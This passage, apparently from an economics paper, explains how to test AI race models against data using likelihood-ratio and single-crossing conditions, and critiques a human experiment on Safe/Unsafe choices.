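The data pass if and only if the shares satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property. In case A, the ratios of severe to mild shares are 0.4, 1 and 2.5, which rise with the length of testing, so the data pass. In case B, the ratios are 0.4, 1.67 and 1.5. The data fail because the ratio falls from 1.67 to 1.5, even though developers test longer when the danger is severe.

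This is a joint test of the payoff and the evidence. A failure may mean that the payoff lacks single crossing, or that the internal evidence doesn't track danger in the likelihood-ratio sense. A pass means that some payoff with single crossing and some well-ordered evidence could together have produced the data. Bhatt shows that no other kind of payoff could have produced the data, but only for the case of two levels of danger and two actions.

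Claims about how rivals react to each other need a different test. In *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games*, Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2025) test whether the choices of many groups could be equilibria of games in which every player's payoff has single crossing. They apply the test to airlines' decisions about whether to enter a market. For an AI race, the data might cover many pairs of laboratories, with each laboratory choosing to pause or race at three sizes of prize. Each pair has four possible outcomes at each prize, so there are 4³ = 64 possible patterns across the three. The analyst keeps the patterns that single-crossing payoffs could produce in equilibrium and checks whether some mixture of them matches the observed share of pairs with each outcome at each prize.

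Suppose the hypothesis is that a larger prize encourages racing and a racing rival discourages it. Two developers that both race for a small prize must then both race for a larger one, so the share of pairs in which both race cannot fall as the prize grows. We can test this without a formula for the payoffs or a rule for choosing among several equilibria, but we must assume that the mix of payoff functions among the pairs is the same at every prize size. Passing the test means only that the data cannot refute the hypothesis, as Lazzati and colleagues put it.

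Position doesn't meet these requirements in the human experiment, because it resulted from players' earlier moves. The cap comes closer, since the researchers set it. But they recruited the 10 per cent group in a later wave, and 67 of its 97 members in the analysis were from South Africa, compared with 24 of 105 under the 60 per cent cap, so the groups may have differed in more than the cap. Players could choose only Safe or Unsafe, so the data cover a single pair of choices, whereas a real developer can choose among many speeds.

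The stakes also differed. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £5, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, while a disaster in most race models hurts everyone. Data on real laboratories are much more limited, because there are only a few laboratories, their payoffs change with the technology, and nobody can observe what the same laboratory would have done with a larger prize or a slower rival.
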